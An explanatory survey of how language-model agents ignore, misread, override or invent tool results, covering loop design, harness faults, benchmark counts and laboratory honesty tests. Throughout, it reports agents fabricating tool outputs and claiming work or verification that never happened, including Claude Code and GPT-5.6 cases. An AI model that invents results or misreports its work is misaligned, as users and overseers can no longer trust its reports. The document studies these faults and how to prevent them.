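# When language-model agents ignore or contradict what their tools return

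## What does it mean for an agent to ignore a tool result?

A large language model is a program that continues a text. A language-model agent is such a model running in a loop with tools. At each step, it writes some reasoning, calls a tool such as a web search or a shell command, and reads the result. People use agents to write software, operate websites and edit documents, and all of this work depends on the model reading those results correctly. If a test run reports three failures and the agent then writes that the tests pass, the agent has failed even though the tool worked. Researchers have called this hallucination, poor grounding or failure to integrate observations, but these terms do not always cover the same events.

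### The loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the loop its usual form, in which three kinds of text alternate. A thought is reasoning in plain language, which changes nothing outside the model and returns nothing to it. An action is a tool call. An observation is the text that the tool or the environment returns, including error messages and empty results. A trajectory is the full ordered record of a run, from the opening request to the final answer.

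The model writes the thoughts and the actions. The observations come from the harness, the ordinary program around the model that builds its prompt, runs its tool calls and inserts the results. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, a benchmark in which agents operate copies of office services such as Slack and Google Calendar, print a prompt that spells this division out. The model must put its reasoning in one tagged field and a single shell command in another, and then "wait for the result". The harness picks out the command and runs it in a sealed-off environment. (A language model cannot wait in any ordinary sense, so the harness has to cut the text off there, for instance with a stop sequence, a string that makes generation halt.)

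In symbols, let g be the goal, r_t the thought at step t, a_t the action and o_t the observation that the action brings back. The history after t steps is then

h_t = (o_0, r_1, a_1, o_1, …, r_t, a_t, o_t),

where o_0 is whatever the agent sees at the start. The model receives g and h_t and writes the next thought and the next action. The harness carries out the action, adds the new observation to the end, and the cycle repeats. This follows the notation of Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, except that they write the history as τ; Yao and colleagues call it the context.

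The model can use only this text and what it learned in training. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent program sends the whole prompt to the model, runs any tool the model requests, appends the reasoning and the calls to the prompt, and sends it again, so the prompt grows with every step. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that each model has a context window, a limit on the tokens (words or pieces of words) it can handle in one call, and that an agent making hundreds of tool calls could exhaust it. Some agent programs drop or shorten old results to make room. The model has no access to a dropped result, so it would be wrong to call the agent negligent for not using it.

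The loop should keep reasoning tied to facts because each thought follows a new result from outside the model. Yao and colleagues argued that a model reasoning without tools makes up facts and carries early errors forward. They tested Google's PaLM-540B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two or more Wikipedia passages, first with reasoning alone and then with the ability to search Wikipedia as well. They labelled by hand 50 right and 50 wrong answers from each condition. Made-up facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without search and none of the failures with it. Some right answers also relied on something made up, 14% of them without search and 6% with it.

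However, faulty reasoning made up 47% of the failures with tools, against 16% without, and the model often repeated the same thought and action over and over. Overall accuracy with tools was slightly lower on HotpotQA (27.4% against 29.4%) but higher on a fact-checking test. *ReAct* also reported gains on planning tasks, but *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced them to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the test problems, rather than to interleaving thoughts with actions. That criticism does not address the Wikipedia comparison, but that comparison is based on only 50 failures per condition from a 2022 model.

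The loop guarantees less than its rationale suggests, because it shows the model each observation before the next thought but does not force the model to use it. *ReAct* gives an example in which an agent in a household text game, prompted to act without writing thoughts, kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink after the game had shown that the sink did not hold one. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) tested for this behavior by planting solutions to the tasks in the agents' environments. The agents usually found the solutions but often did not use them.

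### Four departures from a result

A made-up example shows the different ways an agent can ignore a tool result. A customer asks a shop's support agent when an order will arrive. The agent calls an order lookup tool, which returns the status "cancelled". The agent should conclude that the order won't arrive and that the customer needs to know. Each of the following thoughts instead ignores or contradicts what the tool returned.

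| Departure | The agent's next thought (constructed) |
|---|---|
| Neglected observation | "The customer wants a delivery date. Standard shipping takes five days, so I will promise Friday." |
| Misread observation | "The lookup shows a cancellation request that the shop has yet to approve, so the order can still go out." |
| Overridden observation | "The lookup says cancelled, but the customer paid this morning and shops do not cancel paid orders. I will treat the order as active." |
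| Invented observation | "The order is cancelled, and the refund tool reports that 40 euros went back to the card on Monday." (The agent never called a refund tool.) |

An agent neglects an observation when the observation is in its input and relevant, but its later reasoning does not take it into account. It misreads an observation when it uses the result in its reasoning but gives it the wrong meaning. It overrides an observation when it sets the result aside in favour of a prior belief, which may come from training or from expectations it formed earlier in the run. It invents an observation when it writes a tool result that no tool returned. In the last row of the table, the agent reads "cancelled" correctly, and its only error is adding a refund report.

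An agent can mention a result and still neglect it. *LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that answer geographic questions while the world changes, distinguishes "having information" from "using it as a condition on a decision", since an agent can repeat a relevant fact and still commit to an answer that the fact rules out. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, and one of the runs is a good example. A verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified without taking this into account. This would count as overriding only if the agent had weighed the remark against some other belief and chosen the belief.

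An agent can be right to reject a tool result if it has good grounds, because tools sometimes return stale, partial or false results. In experiments with faulty tools, *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that the most harmful faults returned a plausible fragment that the agent did not question.

### How MIRAGE-Bench divides the same ground

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) sort agents' errors by what each error is unfaithful to. They take moments when agents tend to make mistakes from runs in six existing test environments, save everything the model would see then, and ask a model for the next action. They chose moments when the saved input holds enough evidence for a correct decision, so missing information should not explain a failure.

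An action is unfaithful to the task instructions if it violates the goal, breaks a constraint or is based on wishes the user never expressed. It is unfaithful to the interaction history if it conflicts with what earlier steps established, as when an agent repeats a finished step. It is unfaithful to the environment observations if it misrepresents or disregards what the agent currently sees. The standard example is clicking a button that is not on the page.

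*MIRAGE-Bench* would classify neglecting, misreading or overriding a tool result under environment observations if that result is the latest one, and under interaction history if further steps have followed it. An agent that promises delivery straight after reading "cancelled" and one that does so ten steps later would therefore fall into different categories, even though they have made the same mistake. The benchmark has no separate category for invented observations. The closest case Zhang and colleagues describe is an agent that received no reply from a user, made one up and acted on it, which fits best under environment observations. None of these departures belongs under task instructions, though one may lead an agent to breach its instructions.

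In one case from the benchmark, an agent had to notify several colleagues about problems with their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open Mark Johnson's conversation, but the click was malformed and the screen stayed on Mike's. The agent ignored the unchanged screen, carried on as if it had switched, and sent Mark's password information to Mike.

In a borderline case, an agent asked a colleague for a list of meeting participants, and the colleague asked which department had organised the meeting. The agent's input did not contain the answer. DeepSeek-chat replied that it was Engineering, while Gemini 2.5 Flash went back to its user to ask. DeepSeek-chat's reply is a fabrication, meaning that the agent asserted as fact something the tools did not return or support. It is not an invented observation, because the model did not present it as the output of a tool.

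Testing for faithfulness to the input also misses some errors. If the harness leaves an invented result in the history, later steps that build on it agree with the history but are still false. The judge has to go back to the step where the result first appeared and check whether a tool produced it.

The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies errors by the stage at which they occur: reasoning, execution, perception, memorisation or communication. In its formal model, the agent has a "belief state", its own picture of the world, which it updates after each observation. This classification suits a designer who can tell which component failed. In the order example, however, the agent might have lost the word "cancelled" in perception or while updating its belief, and the record looks the same either way. Sorting by departure requires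 only the observation and the text that followed it.

### Two faults that resemble a departure

Agents sometimes call a tool that does not exist, or call a real one with a made-up customer number. The fault lies in the action, before any result comes back, and that result may be an accurate error message. *MIRAGE-Bench* accordingly classifies the use of a "fabricated API set" (tool functions that the model made up) under task instructions. The error scheme in *Agent-Diff* likewise lists invented endpoints and parameter values separately from false claims of success and from continuing despite contradictory error messages.

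An agent can choose the wrong function out of ignorance and then ignore the result in the same run. Pysklo and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to organise research files into a "hub" in Box, a file-storage service, without giving it any documentation. The model tried Box's older collections function, got an empty response, checked the list of collections, found only the default "Favorites", and declared the task complete. Box had introduced the functions that let programs manage hubs in July 2025, after the training data of most of the tested models ended, so ignorance easily explains the wrong choice of function. It doesn't excuse declaring success after an empty response, which ignores the result. When the researchers supplied the documentation, the same model used the right functions and finished the task.

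Not every study separates the two. Wang and colleagues' fabrication category includes both placeholder arguments, such as a dummy key for a mapping service, and facts or lookup results that an agent asserted without having observed them.

The other fault is that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced its answer. Researchers also call such reasoning unfaithful, but here the word describes how the text relates to the model's inner workings, whereas in *MIRAGE-Bench* it describes how an action relates to the input. The reasoning can omit a tool result that affected the output or cite one that didn't. In the order example, a model might decline to promise a date because the lookup returned "cancelled", yet write nothing about the cancellation. Or it might write "the lookup shows the order is cancelled" when an earlier complaint from the customer had already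 determined its answer.

### What a transcript can show

A transcript shows what information the agent had and what it wrote, but not what the model relied on.

Even whether evidence was available to the agent takes some care to establish. Wang and colleagues had their annotator record whether agents used a piece of contradicting evidence, acknowledged it without acting on it, had it in their input but never mentioned it, or never saw it, in which case they could not have ignored it. *SSCBench* (2026), which examines experiments that inject faults into tool calls, points out that a later call may reveal the true state in time, only after the error has had its effect, or never. Two runs with the same fault and the same bad outcome can therefore call for different judgments.

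Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) respect the limit in their error-labelling rules for *AlphaDiana*, a system for measuring agents on reasoning tasks. Their label for this family of errors applies when available and relevant feedback is "ignored, misread, contradicted, or not incorporated", which covers everything in the table above except invention. The annotator has to point to the observation and to the later reasoning or action that is incompatible with it. Failed calls and defective sources have separate labels, and Zhou and colleagues state that their labels mark observable indicators and leave root causes open. *LiveGeo* similarly notes that, when an agent dealing with several events at once left one out, the record establishes the omission but does not prove that the other events distracted the agent.

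A model can write the same thoughts whether it neglects a tool result or silently overrides it, so written thoughts may reveal less than some researchers have hoped. Yao and colleagues held that people could inspect them to understand the basis of a model's decisions, and Zhang and colleagues write that an agent's internal reasoning "becomes observable" in this format. To find out whether the model relied on the word "cancelled" in a tool result, an experimenter has to change it to "shipped", run the step again and see whether the next action changes.

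## How does an agent come to write its own observation?

A language model invents an observation the same way it writes everything else, by continuing the text so far. In the text-based version of the loop, which *ReAct* popularised, a whole run is one document. Each part begins with a label such as "Thought:", "Action:" or "Observation:", and the prompt often includes a few finished examples in this format. An observation follows every action in those examples, so once the model has written an action, the most likely next line is "Observation:", followed by text that looks like the tool's output. The document itself contains no signal for the model to stop and let another program write the next part.

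The harness has to make that happen, and it usually does so with a stop sequence. One turn of the loop then goes as follows:

1. The harness sends the document to the software that serves the model, and names "Observation:" as the stop sequence.
2. The model writes a thought and an action, and starts the next line with "Observation:".
3. The serving software recognises the stop sequence, ends generation and returns the text that came before it.
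4. The harness finds the action in that text and runs the tool.
5. The harness adds "Observation:" and the tool's real output to the document, and sends the longer document back to the model.

Supplying the stop sequence can take a single line of code. In LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, the function that does this for one ReAct agent returns a line break followed by "Observation:". Supermodel's *_stop()*, a page documenting the library's code, reproduces the line.

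Without the stop, the model keeps going. In the notation of the previous section, its completion after step t becomes

(r_{t+1}, a_{t+1}, ô_{t+1}, r_{t+2}, …),

where the hat marks an observation that the model wrote. The model draws ô_{t+1} from p(o | g, h_t, r_{t+1}, a_{t+1}), its own estimate of what such a tool would return at this point. The real o_{t+1} comes from running the action. The two will often match when the result is easy to guess, such as a confirmation that a file was saved. They are least likely to match when the agent really needs the tool.

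A user of LlamaIndex, another library for building agents, had this problem with a tool that picks a computer game for a customer. The user's function ignored the customer's preference and returned either Final Fantasy or Call of Duty at random, along with a web address. The agent's record showed a call with the preference "racing", followed by an observation that named Forza Horizon and gave no web address. The function could not have returned that observation. But Forza Horizon is a racing game and the other two are not, so the invented result suited the request better than a real one would have, and someone who checked only for that would have accepted it.

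### How the handover fails

The simplest failure is that nobody set a stop sequence. A developer can also set one that has no effect, because some models and interfaces ignore or reject the parameter. For example, OpenAI's interface did not support it for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models from 2025. The agent library may also drop an unsupported setting without warning the developer. A developer can easily test for this by asking the model to write the stop sequence and then a few more words. If the extra words come back, the stop sequence had no effect.

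A stop sequence also works only if the model's output contains it exactly. LangChain's string does not match "Observation 2:", a label in bold, a translated label, or "Observation:" on the same line as the action. It still matches after an extra blank line, because there is still a line break directly before the word. The LlamaIndex user suspected that an unexpected line break before the invented observation was the cause. That line break would not have prevented a match with a string like LangChain's, and the real cause is not clear from the user's record.

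A model sometimes writes an action and goes straight on to "Final Answer:", so a stop sequence at "Observation:" never triggers. What happens next depends on the parser, the part of the harness that picks out actions and answers. If it looks for an action first, it can still run the tool. If it looks for a final answer first, it ends the run, and the user receives an answer that relies on a tool call that was never run.

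In other cases the harness runs the tool but also keeps the invented result. In April 2026 a developer traced this fault in an open-source program that writes reports about social media. The model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a tool call followed by a block of made-up data tagged as the tool's result. The harness correctly picked out the call and ran the tool, then added the model's entire response to the history, including the invented block, followed by the real result. The model now had both versions in its input, and the finished report quoted users who did not exist in the database, one of them with 312 likes and 87 retweets. The tool's log alone would have shown a successful call with a correct result.

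### Gurram's count across 13 agents

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) counted how often agents report results without running a tool, using a harness that had two of these faults. All 13 agents worked in the same text-based loop with simulated tools for tasks such as looking up the weather, creating calendar events and retrieving patient records. The prompt gave each tool's name and purpose but not its parameters. Gurram set no stop sequence, and if a model wrote both an action and a final answer in one completion, the parser accepted the answer and the harness never ran the action.

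Gurram counted a run as fabricated if the agent received no tool output but its final answer still claimed an action or result that required a tool. Empty answers, unfilled placeholders, statements of intent and refusals did not count. The runs come from an experiment that altered one argument of each agent's first tool call. The alteration cannot explain the fabrications, because a run without a tool call had no argument to alter.

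| Agent | Runs | Runs with a tool call | Fabricated, by Gurram's rule | Fabricated, by a model acting as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 37.0% | 42.5% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 200 | 5.0% | 38.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 200 | 59.5% | 18.0% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 76.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 200 | 61.0% | 17.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 200 | 40.0% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
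| GPT-4.1-mini | 200 | 85.0% | 11.0% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 86.0% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| o3-mini | 50 | 88.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 200 | 70.0% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 200 | 99.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 200 | 99.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The rule gives lower bounds. Gurram compared it with GPT-4.1-mini as a judge on all 734 runs without a tool call. The judge also flagged 96% of the runs that the rule flagged, but the rule caught only about two thirds of those the judge flagged. The gap is widest for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A second model gave almost the same verdicts, but no person has yet labelled these runs, so the judge's higher figures are provisional.

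The cause is clearest for the nine proprietary models, which produced 469 runs without a tool call. In 462 of those, the model wrote both an action, which requests a tool, and a final answer in the same completion. The harness then ended the run before the tool could return anything. Gurram did not keep step-by-step logs for the four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). These include Hermes, which has the highest rate by Gurram's rule, so the same explanation is likely for Hermes but unconfirmed.

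The harness alone does not determine the fabrication rate, since the models still differed in what they wrote when no observation arrived. According to the judge, GPT-4.1-mini fabricated a result in 28 of the 30 runs where it made no tool call, while GPT-4o-mini did so in only 29 of 120.

The interface can affect how often a model calls tools. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% with native function calling, where tool calls and tool results travel as separate typed messages. The comparison changes more than the message format, because native function calling normally also gives the model each tool's parameters, which Gurram's prompt left out. It also measures tool calls rather than fabrication, so it does not directly show how far fabrication fell.

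Gurram also checked whether the simulated tools were causing the fabrication. In a pilot, four OpenAI models did the same 80 tasks twice, once with simulated tools and once with real ones: a web search, a Python interpreter, a calculator and a file reader. Here a run counted as fabricated if the agent made no successful tool call and still gave a confident answer. The rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones. The rate with real tools was therefore 2.2 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval: 5.6 points lower to 1.2 points higher), well within the 10-point margin Gurram had set in advance for treating the two conditions as equivalent.

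Taken on its own, GPT-4.1 did not meet that limit, because its rate was 8.8 points lower with real tools. But in most of the runs that differed between the two conditions, the difference began with whether the model called a tool at all, before any tool could have influenced it, which suggests ordinary variation between runs. GPT-4o fabricated nothing in the main experiment but fabricated in 8.8% of the pilot's simulated runs. The pilot used different tasks and a different definition of fabrication, so a zero in the table does not mean that a model never fabricates.

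All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and none is among the leading models of late 2026. Gurram also stresses that the rates are specific to these models in this harness. They are good evidence that a parser rule can cause widespread fabrication, but they do not show how often a current agent in a well-built harness fabricates a result.

The same fault can distort other measurements. In an earlier version of the study, Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared to reject 95% of the corrupted calls that Gurram injected. The model had made hardly any calls, so there was almost nothing to corrupt.

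### What native function calling fixes

With native function calling, the developer sends a machine-readable description of each tool along with the conversation. When the model requests a tool, the serving software converts the request into a dedicated type of message and ends the model's turn. The harness runs the tool and returns the output as another typed message, usually with an identifier that links it to the request.

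This removes most of the problems with labels. The developer no longer has to predict how the model will spell "Observation:", and the harness no longer has to search running text for an action. If the model writes something that resembles a tool result, that text arrives in the model's own message, so the harness can tell it apart from a real result by its type, though someone who reads only the final answer still can't.

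The model is still generating text, though, and the serving software has to turn some of it into a call. In *better models worse tools*, the programmer Armin Ronacher distinguishes two ways to get a well-formed call. A developer can ask the model for the right format and check the result afterwards, or the serving software can block every token that would break the format. Without such blocking, the model is "merely following a learned convention". Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have described calls that broke this convention. The opening tag turned into a stray word such as "count" or "court", the arguments appeared in the chat as ordinary text, and the model carried on as if the call had worked.

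Blocking invalid tokens guarantees the form of a tool call once the model has begun one, but the model can still skip the call and write "According to my search" when no search took place. *Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts* tested for such false claims in 148 experiments on five models. Qwen3 often made them, while the Llama models and Kimi K2 passed. There were too few experiments for the exact rates to mean much, but the contrast fits Gurram's finding that models behave differently in the same situation.

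A model can also start writing its own observations during a run. TechNewsWorld describes an agent whose harness compressed old turns and left a marker wherever a tool had run. The designers expected the markers to reinforce the rule that every action needs a real tool call. After many compressed turns, the model began to write the markers itself, as plain text, without calling a tool. The harness compressed these turns too, and the false markers became indistinguishable from the real ones. As in the text-based loop, the history contained a pattern that the model could continue.

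### Invented results in Claude Code

Although Claude Code exchanges typed messages with its model, by early June 2026 users were reporting invented tool results, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), a page by an independent developer of safety add-ons for Claude Code, summarises two reports from the program's public issue tracker. In issue 63538, the model made up tool output, and even a user instruction, when a batch of parallel calls came back partly cancelled or apparently empty. In issue 63884, Opus 4.8 began giving results before its parallel tasks had finished. On June 3 the two issues had 15 and 11 reactions from other users.

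The likely trigger is how Claude Code handles several tool calls at once. It can run a batch of calls in parallel, and if one fails, it cancels the rest. The model then receives either nothing or a cancellation notice instead of the output it requested. The developer, who also sells a handbook on this kind of failure, says the model sometimes writes the output it expected. This fits how the text-based loop fails, since in both cases the model has a request with no result and writes a plausible continuation. However, the explanation rests on users' reports, not on an experiment that deliberately cancels calls and measures how the model responds.

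*Two unrelated Claude Code Opus 4.8 failures hit the same week* (Yurukusa, 2026), by the same developer, describes cases that do not involve a cancelled batch. A user asked for the price of a flight, and the model answered $891 per person before the search had returned. The real fare was about $645. On June 10 another user inspected the raw log of a session and found no trace of a tool call the model claimed to have made. Two days later a third user reported that the model had claimed to publish a software release and edit files, again with no matching calls in the log. Some users got the model to acknowledge the habit and promise to stop, but it did the same thing on the next turn.

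These last reports are stronger evidence than the earlier ones because the users compared the model's claims with a log that the model does not write. They still don't show how often this happens, since nobody knows how many sessions went well. By June 12, Yurukusa had found no announcement of a fix from Anthropic. Several users reported that the problem disappeared or became much rarer when they went back to the previous model, Opus 4.7, though Yurukusa points out that no controlled test supports this.

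A related fault in Claude Code starts from real tool output. When a session grows long, the program replaces the older part with a summary. According to *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026), when commands timed out, these summaries recorded their partial output as confirmed results. Later sessions, including sessions with newer models, took these claims as fact and did not check them again.

### What the laboratories have measured

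OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models for false claims about tools and finished work, and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two such tests. In one, the model does coding tasks, and OpenAI counts how often its closing message misleads the user, for instance about what it has done or checked, which tools it could use, or whether it is still working in the background. In the other, the model gets a task that normally needs a web search, but the search tool is unavailable, and OpenAI counts how often the final message doesn't mention this.

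At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model from July 2026, made misleading statements in the coding test four times as often as GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and failed to mention the missing search tool ten times as often. On slightly updated versions of both tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 8 times as often as the cheaper GPT-6 Sol in the coding test and nearly 16 times as often in the search test. Between the smallest models in each family, GPT-5.6 Luna failed about three times as often as GPT-6 Luna in both tests.

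These are large improvements within one generation of models, but the test results don't measure how often the failures happen in ordinary use. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonest statements and ran both tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage such statements. The tests also count failures other than invented results. For example, a model that answers from memory without saying so when the search tool is down fails the second test, even if it never claims to have searched.

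To test a new model in conditions closer to ordinary use, OpenAI replays past conversations and has the model write the last turn. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI used a replay of ChatGPT conversations to predict that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. The card also describes a case from OpenAI's internal use in which GPT-5.6 Sol updated a research draft to state that an equation had been computed and verified, although it had not. When someone challenged the claim, the model found that its script had assigned the known target value instead of calculating the result.

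The card also describes tests with unreliable tools. GPT-5.6 Sol often recognised in its reasoning that a tool was unavailable, and sometimes planned to say so, but its final response could still present unverified work as done. In these cases the false claim first appeared in the final response, so someone who read only the reasoning would have expected an honest answer.

Anthropic has reported similar progress. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how earlier Claude models often wrote both a tool call and its result, as if a command line or database had responded. Mythos Preview wrote that it did not have the tool and offered an alternative. On the missing-capabilities part of the test, it scored 84.8%, against 61.8% for the best earlier model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the laboratories' figures, this comes closest to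 measuring invented observations in the strict sense. Mythos Preview may still have failed in about 15% of cases, on a test that Anthropic designed to provoke such failures.

Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's reading of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those two models, gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. A summary can be dishonest without mentioning a tool, for instance by leaving out a known defect, so this rate does not measure how often models invent tool results. Gurram's rule is narrower than any of the laboratories' tests because it requires that the agent received no tool output, but it has been applied only to older models.

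### Repairs in the harness

Developers can prevent most invented observations in a text-based loop without changing the model. Gurram recommends native function calling, a stop sequence after the action, or a parser that rejects a final answer that follows an action that has not run. Developers who must keep the text-based format can combine the stop sequence and the parser with stricter handling of the history.

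The most dependable fix is for the harness to cut the model's text after the first complete action and run that action. This removes any invented observation, however the model spelled its label, along with any later thoughts and any final answer based on it. It works even when the serving software ignores the stop sequence. The stop sequence is still worth setting because it avoids generating text that the harness would discard. The cut should come at the end of the action's arguments, since a harness that searches for the word "Observation" could miss variant spellings.

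The harness should also refuse a final answer that shares a completion with an unexecuted call. If the parser always finds the action first, the cut already handles this. The rule matters when the model garbles the call and the parser can read only the answer. The harness can then return an error stating that no tool ran and let the model try again. It needs a limit on attempts, and the run should end as a failure when the agent reaches that limit, because accepting the last answer would bring back the original fault.

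A result that the model wrote should never enter the history as a tool result. The developer who found the made-up social media users proposed deleting every block tagged as a tool result from the model's response before storing it. That would have worked in this case, but it would miss a block that the model left unclosed or labelled differently. It is safer to store only the model's text up to the end of the tool call, then add the result that the tool returned. The developer also proposed telling the model never to write such blocks, which is easy to do but works only if the model follows the instruction.

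When a harness summarizes old turns, it can copy each tool's status, such as "timed out" or "cancelled", from its own log instead of relying on the model's account. For parallel calls, it can return a separate message for each call that did not run, so that no call is left without a response. These messages may not be enough on their own, since the Claude Code reports include cases where the model invented results after a notice of cancellation.

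Gurram did not rerun the 13 agents with a stop sequence or a stricter parser, so the size of the benefit is an inference. The inference is fairly safe for this harness, because 462 of the 469 runs failed in exactly the way these repairs block. These repairs would not help with the Claude Code sessions in which the model claimed to have used a tool but the log contained no call. In those sessions the harness had no action to run and no false result to delete, so only comparing the answer with the log could have exposed the claim.

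## How often do agents disregard evidence they already have?

An agent can also neglect, misread or override a correct tool result that the harness has passed to the model. Several groups of researchers have counted such cases by reading the records of failed runs. Their figures range from less than 1% of failures to more than 60%, mainly because they counted different events.

### An early count from 2022

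Among the HotpotQA failures that Yao and colleagues labelled by hand for their tool-using agent, reasoning errors made up 47% and made-up facts or reasoning none. Unhelpful searches accounted for 23%. In the other 29%, the agent had the right answer but worded it differently from the reference answer, so exact matching scored it as wrong. Without those cases, reasoning errors account for about two thirds of the failures. (A sample of exactly 50 cannot produce these odd percentages, so its size was probably slightly different.)

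These categories don't show how often the agent ignored a search result. "Hallucination" meant made-up reasoning or facts, and "reasoning error" meant any wrong reasoning, including getting stuck in repeated steps. If the agent found the right passage but overlooked or misread it, that would count as a reasoning error, and so would a slip of logic. The agent could therefore have ignored many search results even with a hallucination count of zero.

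In the unhelpful searches, the agent had no useful evidence to ignore. The search tool was deliberately weak, returning the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page or the next sentence that contained a given phrase. Yao and colleagues observed that an empty or useless result often derailed the agent's reasoning, and that the agent then had trouble finding a new approach.

### Unused evidence in 95 failed runs

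Wang and colleagues asked whether failed runs contained evidence against the agent's error, and what the agents did with that evidence. Most of their runs come from Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed attempts at questions that require web browsing and other tools. Of these, 58 are from Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs agents that browse, read files and write code, and 126 are from CaptainAgent, where a manager assembles a team of experts for each question. A second collection, MAD, added 19 runs from seven systems.

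Wang and colleagues dropped seven runs that were too long to read in one pass, and their budget ran out before they covered the rest. They completed 96 records: 29 from Magentic-One, 59 from CaptainAgent and 8 from MAD. One of the MAD runs ended with a correct answer, which left 95 failures.

A separate instance of Claude annotated each run. It read the whole run and then filled in a form with 38 fields. It had to record the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, the kind of fault, and the step at which the failing output appeared. It also had to record whether any observation or message before that step contradicted the error, and whether an agent had used that evidence. For each step it named, it had to point to a place in the record so that a reader could check it.

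In 68 of the 95 failed runs (72%), the record contained contradicting evidence before the failure. Agents acted on it in 7 of those runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged. Agents therefore left available evidence unused in 60 runs, which is 88% of the 68 and 63% of all 95. In the remaining run, probably no agent saw the evidence, since that was the only other option on the form.

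That figure is an upper limit for ignored tool results, because the evidence could also be a message from another agent. It is also unclear whether the agent in each of the 41 silent cases overlooked the evidence or rejected it without saying so.

An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded in some way in 34, usually with a retry or a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the agent's next action but still relied on the belief that had caused the problem, so the problem came back in another form.

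Unused evidence was most common in Magentic-One, where 90% of the failed runs contained contradicting evidence, compared with 64% for CaptainAgent. Magentic-One's runs were also much longer, with a median of 33 steps against 9, so there was more time for such evidence to turn up. But about 16 of its 29 runs ended abruptly because the model provider's content filter rejected a request, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The agents in those runs might still have used the evidence if the run had continued.

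### How an error starts and why it survives

Although unused evidence was common, the first fault was a misread or dropped observation in only 10 of the 95 runs (11%). In 40 runs it was a wrong decision despite adequate information, and in 25 it was a fabrication. The other 20 started with problems such as a garbled handoff between agents, a faulty interface or a defective task description.

Making an error is different from failing to correct it, because every later result can contradict the error and every later step is a chance to correct it. In the Who&When runs, the error occurred a median of 18% of the way through, and the failing output appeared a median of 67% of the run's length later, so there was usually a long stretch in which contrary evidence could appear.

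Suppose the shop's support agent assumes that the order will arrive on Friday before it looks anything up. The lookup then returns "cancelled", but the agent still promises Friday. Wang and colleagues' form would record the origin as a fabrication, because the agent asserted something it had not observed. It would also record unused evidence, because the agent ignored the lookup result. This run would count toward the 88% but not the 11%.

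Even so, the 11% figure probably understates how often a departure from the evidence led to the error, because a wrong decision despite adequate information can be very close to neglecting or overriding a result. In 32 of the 68 runs with contradicting evidence, that evidence was already in the record when the agent made the error. At most 10 of those errors can have started as a misread or dropped observation, so in at least 22 runs the agent made some other kind of error despite having contrary evidence in the record. Wang and colleagues found the kind of error the hardest item on the form to decide, and they expect a human check to change some of these labels.

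The failing output came a median of 8.5 steps after an agent misread or dropped an observation, compared with 6 steps after a wrong decision and 5 after a fabrication. The 8.5 figure is based on only ten runs.

### Counts from coding, debates and travel planning

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The runs came from seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each in three harnesses. Annotators identified the error that determined each failure and assigned it one cause. In 4.4% of failures the agent had misread a command's output, and in 4.1% it had continued despite evidence against its assumption. The total of 8.5% is close to Wang and colleagues' 11%, and both figures describe how errors start.

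The largest category, at 30.7%, was the false premise, in which an agent acts on an assumption it hasn't checked. Some of these cases are also misread observations. In Zhao and colleagues' example, an agent running on Gemini tried to create a directory with administrator rights and received the message "sudo: not found". This means that `sudo` is not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and built the directory in the wrong place. The agent misread the message, so the true share of misread observations must be higher than 4.4%.

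Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They had groups of three to seven agents debate a question for up to five rounds, reading each other's answers between rounds. Of 7,300 debates, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had lasted more than one round. In 300 of the 3,211 (9.3%), agents ignored a tool result or other evidence or failed to share it, and in 14 (0.4%) they misread one.

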